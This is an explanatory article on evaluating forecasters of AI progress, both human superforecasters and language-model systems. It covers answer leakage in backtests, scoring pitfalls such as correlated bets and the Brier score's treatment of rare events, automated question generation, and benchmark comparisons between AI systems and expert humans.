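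Results from an earlier period help show whether forecasters' errors reflect a lasting bias or a single surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts from an existential risk tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. According to the institute's post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters underestimated AI the most, and scores on three language and mathematics benchmarks were well above what forecasters expected.

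Superforecasters have therefore underestimated AI progress in two largely separate periods. This is stronger evidence of a lasting tendency than Todd's review alone, but it is still closer to two observations than to 38. Superforecasters and experts did equally well overall, which also shows how an average over topics can hide a weakness in one topic.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute says it hopes to find the panel members who were most accurate on AI benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. The top quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, well above the low median. After a year of fast AI progress, the most accurate members will mainly be people who made high forecasts like these. Their views on jobs or risk may then reflect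 a general expectation of rapid change more than better judgement.

### Leaks in tests of AI forecasters

The shortage of questions may be easier to fix for AI systems than for people, because AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Waiting for outcomes takes months, so most researchers run backtests, which use questions whose outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which the answers leak into these tests.

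A question's inclusion in a test set can reveal its answer. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects resolved questions, including one from 2024 that asked whether any model would score 90 per cent on some benchmark before 2030. That question can only have resolved early if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, could be answered just by knowing that they had already resolved. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

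Even the lower rate matters. If a system would have a Brier score of 0.18 without access to any answers, but has access to 3.8 per cent of them, its average score falls by 0.007. Removing an 8-percentage-point error from every forecast would have about the same effect.

Search engines also leak later information, because pages change after their stated publication date and ranking algorithms reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic. Training data can also extend past a developer's stated cutoff. When a prompt told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. It may have guessed the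 date, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

A model's release date is a safer limit for a backtest than its stated cutoff, but using it shortens the period from which researchers can draw questions. The backtest then has fewer questions, which reduces its statistical power, and it can test only short-range forecasts.

### Betting on a hidden cause

Adding questions can even make the best forecaster less likely to win. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden flip of a fair coin decides whether the chance of a yes is two-thirds or one-third on every question in a test. An honest forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed says 50 per cent each time. One gambler says 67 per cent on every question, and another says 33 per cent.

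Paleka and colleagues work this out with log scores, and Brier scores, where lower is better, lead to the same result. The gambler who guesses the coin correctly has an expected score of 0.22 and the gambler who guesses wrong has 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecaster. Averaged over both sides of the coin, each gambler's expected score is 0.28, which is worse than the honest forecaster's. Yet the honest forecaster comes first in only 14 per cent of tests with 10 questions and about 4 per cent of tests with 100. Adding questions makes it clearer which gambler guessed correctly, and that gambler always beats the honest forecaster in the long run.

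Many AI progress outcomes could depend on the same unknown, such as whether a new training method works. A system that assumes it will work, and raises every forecast accordingly, has a good chance of ranking first. Human contestants already use this strategy. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

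Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event affects them all. With many questions per period, a gambler who always bets on the same side beats the honest forecaster half the time over one period. To beat the forecaster over five periods, the gambler has to be right in at least four, which happens 19 per cent of the time.

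The Brier score also gives less weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5 per cent of the time. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate of the common ones, for an average score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score, even though someone worried about AI disasters would rather listen to the first.

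### Questions by the thousand

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write more questions than human organisers easily could. The agents searched the web and turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents kept the 1,499 they rated as excellent, clear and easy to resolve. The researchers collected evidence in October 2025, after the questions were written and before most outcomes were known, and resolved the questions in January 2026.

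Twenty-nine per cent of the events happened. Always forecasting that rate would score 0.207, although nobody knew the rate in advance. The last column gives each model's skill score relative to this constant forecast.

| Model | Brier score | 95% interval | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 | 0.25 |
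| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 | 0.13 |

Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in every bootstrap sample. Its lead is slightly less certain than that suggests. Some of the events could have happened before Google released it, so its release date can't rule out that it learned their outcomes in training. It also worked from evidence that GPT-5 had gathered.

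GPT-5 led GPT-5 Mini by only 0.006, but beat it in 99.1 per cent of the bootstrap samples. These figures imply that the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.1. With 100 questions, GPT-5 would have beaten GPT-5 Mini only about 73 per cent of the time.

Some comparisons need even more questions than this. Bosse and colleagues also had a system break each of 500 questions into smaller ones before forecasting, which improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. They call the improvement significant, but it appeared in 94.4 per cent of bootstrap samples, just short of the 95 per cent usually required even in a one-sided test. Detecting an improvement of that size with 80 per cent power would take about 1,550 questions. The system also researched the smaller questions two days later than the original ones, so fresher news could explain part of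 the gain.

Automatic resolution also introduces wrong answers. An expert checked 100 of the automatic resolutions and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been cancelled. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90 per cent and the resolver records the wrong outcome 2 per cent of the time. The event is then recorded as happening 88.4 per cent of the time, and the expected advantage of forecasting 90 per cent rather than 80 falls from 0.010 to 0.0068. Detecting this smaller advantage takes about 700 questions instead of 282. If 5 per cent of the recorded outcomes are wrong, it takes about 9,400. For events with a true probability of 50 per cent, wrong answers make no difference, because they are equally likely in both directions.

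Questions written from news after the event can also hint at their answers, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021, with no access to news, on one such dataset. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80 per cent of the time, so it must have picked up patterns in the wording. Bosse and colleagues avoid this problem by writing questions before the outcomes exist.

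### Level with the best humans?

By 2026, tests of AI systems against expert humans no longer showed a clear winner. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, combines questions from prediction markets with automatically generated questions about data series. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best language model. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system.

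The superforecasters' most recent forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, so measuring newer systems against them relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

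A stricter baseline is the market price, which a system could simply copy because ForecastBench provides it on market questions. Dominus (2026) counted 527 entries in August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after correction for the number of tests.

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, it scored 173 AI systems on 297 questions. Metaculus reported that the professionals led the ten best systems by 1.25 points per question, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.87 ahead to 2.37 behind. That interval implies the test had 80 per cent power only for gaps of about 5 points or more. It could have detected the leads of 9 to 20 points that professionals had in 2024 and 2025, but not a lead of 2. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson,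 2026) puts the summer gap at 0.26 points in the professionals' favour (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

### Many questions or relevant ones

Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI progress. The largest were regulation, American government, markets and international security. A researcher who wants to know which system forecasts AI progress best therefore has to choose between a large test on other subjects and a small test on AI progress.

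A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose forecasters' true average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and each question adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5 Mini. The correlation between measured and true skill on n questions is

√(0.01²/(0.01² + 0.1²/n)).

Scores on 1,500 general questions have a correlation of 0.97 with general forecasting skill, and scores on 20 questions about AI progress have a correlation of 0.41 with skill at forecasting AI. If the two skills have a correlation of c, the general test has a correlation of 0.97c with skill at forecasting AI, so it is the better guide to that skill whenever c is above 0.42. If shared surprises reduce the 20 AI questions to an effective sample size of 5, this threshold falls to 0.23.

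The large test is therefore better on sampling grounds unless the two skills are only weakly related. Nobody has measured c well. The superforecasters' record suggests that it is well below 1, because people chosen for accuracy in geopolitics were among the furthest off on AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI systems equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, and says researchers now need to study the decline in accuracy on other kinds of question.

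Bosse and colleagues suggest AI development as a subject for future question sets, but writing thousands of such questions may add little independent evidence, because one surprise can affect many of the answers. If the gap between two forecasters' scores on one question had a correlation of 0.1 with the gap on any other, 1,000 questions would be worth about 10 independent ones. Organisers can get more information from the same year by asking about relative progress, such as which of two benchmarks will rise more or which developer will lead. A surprise that lifts all benchmark scores equally then cancels out. But these questions test whether a forecaster understands differences within the field, and a government preparing for dangerous capabilities also needs to know how fast the whole field will advance.
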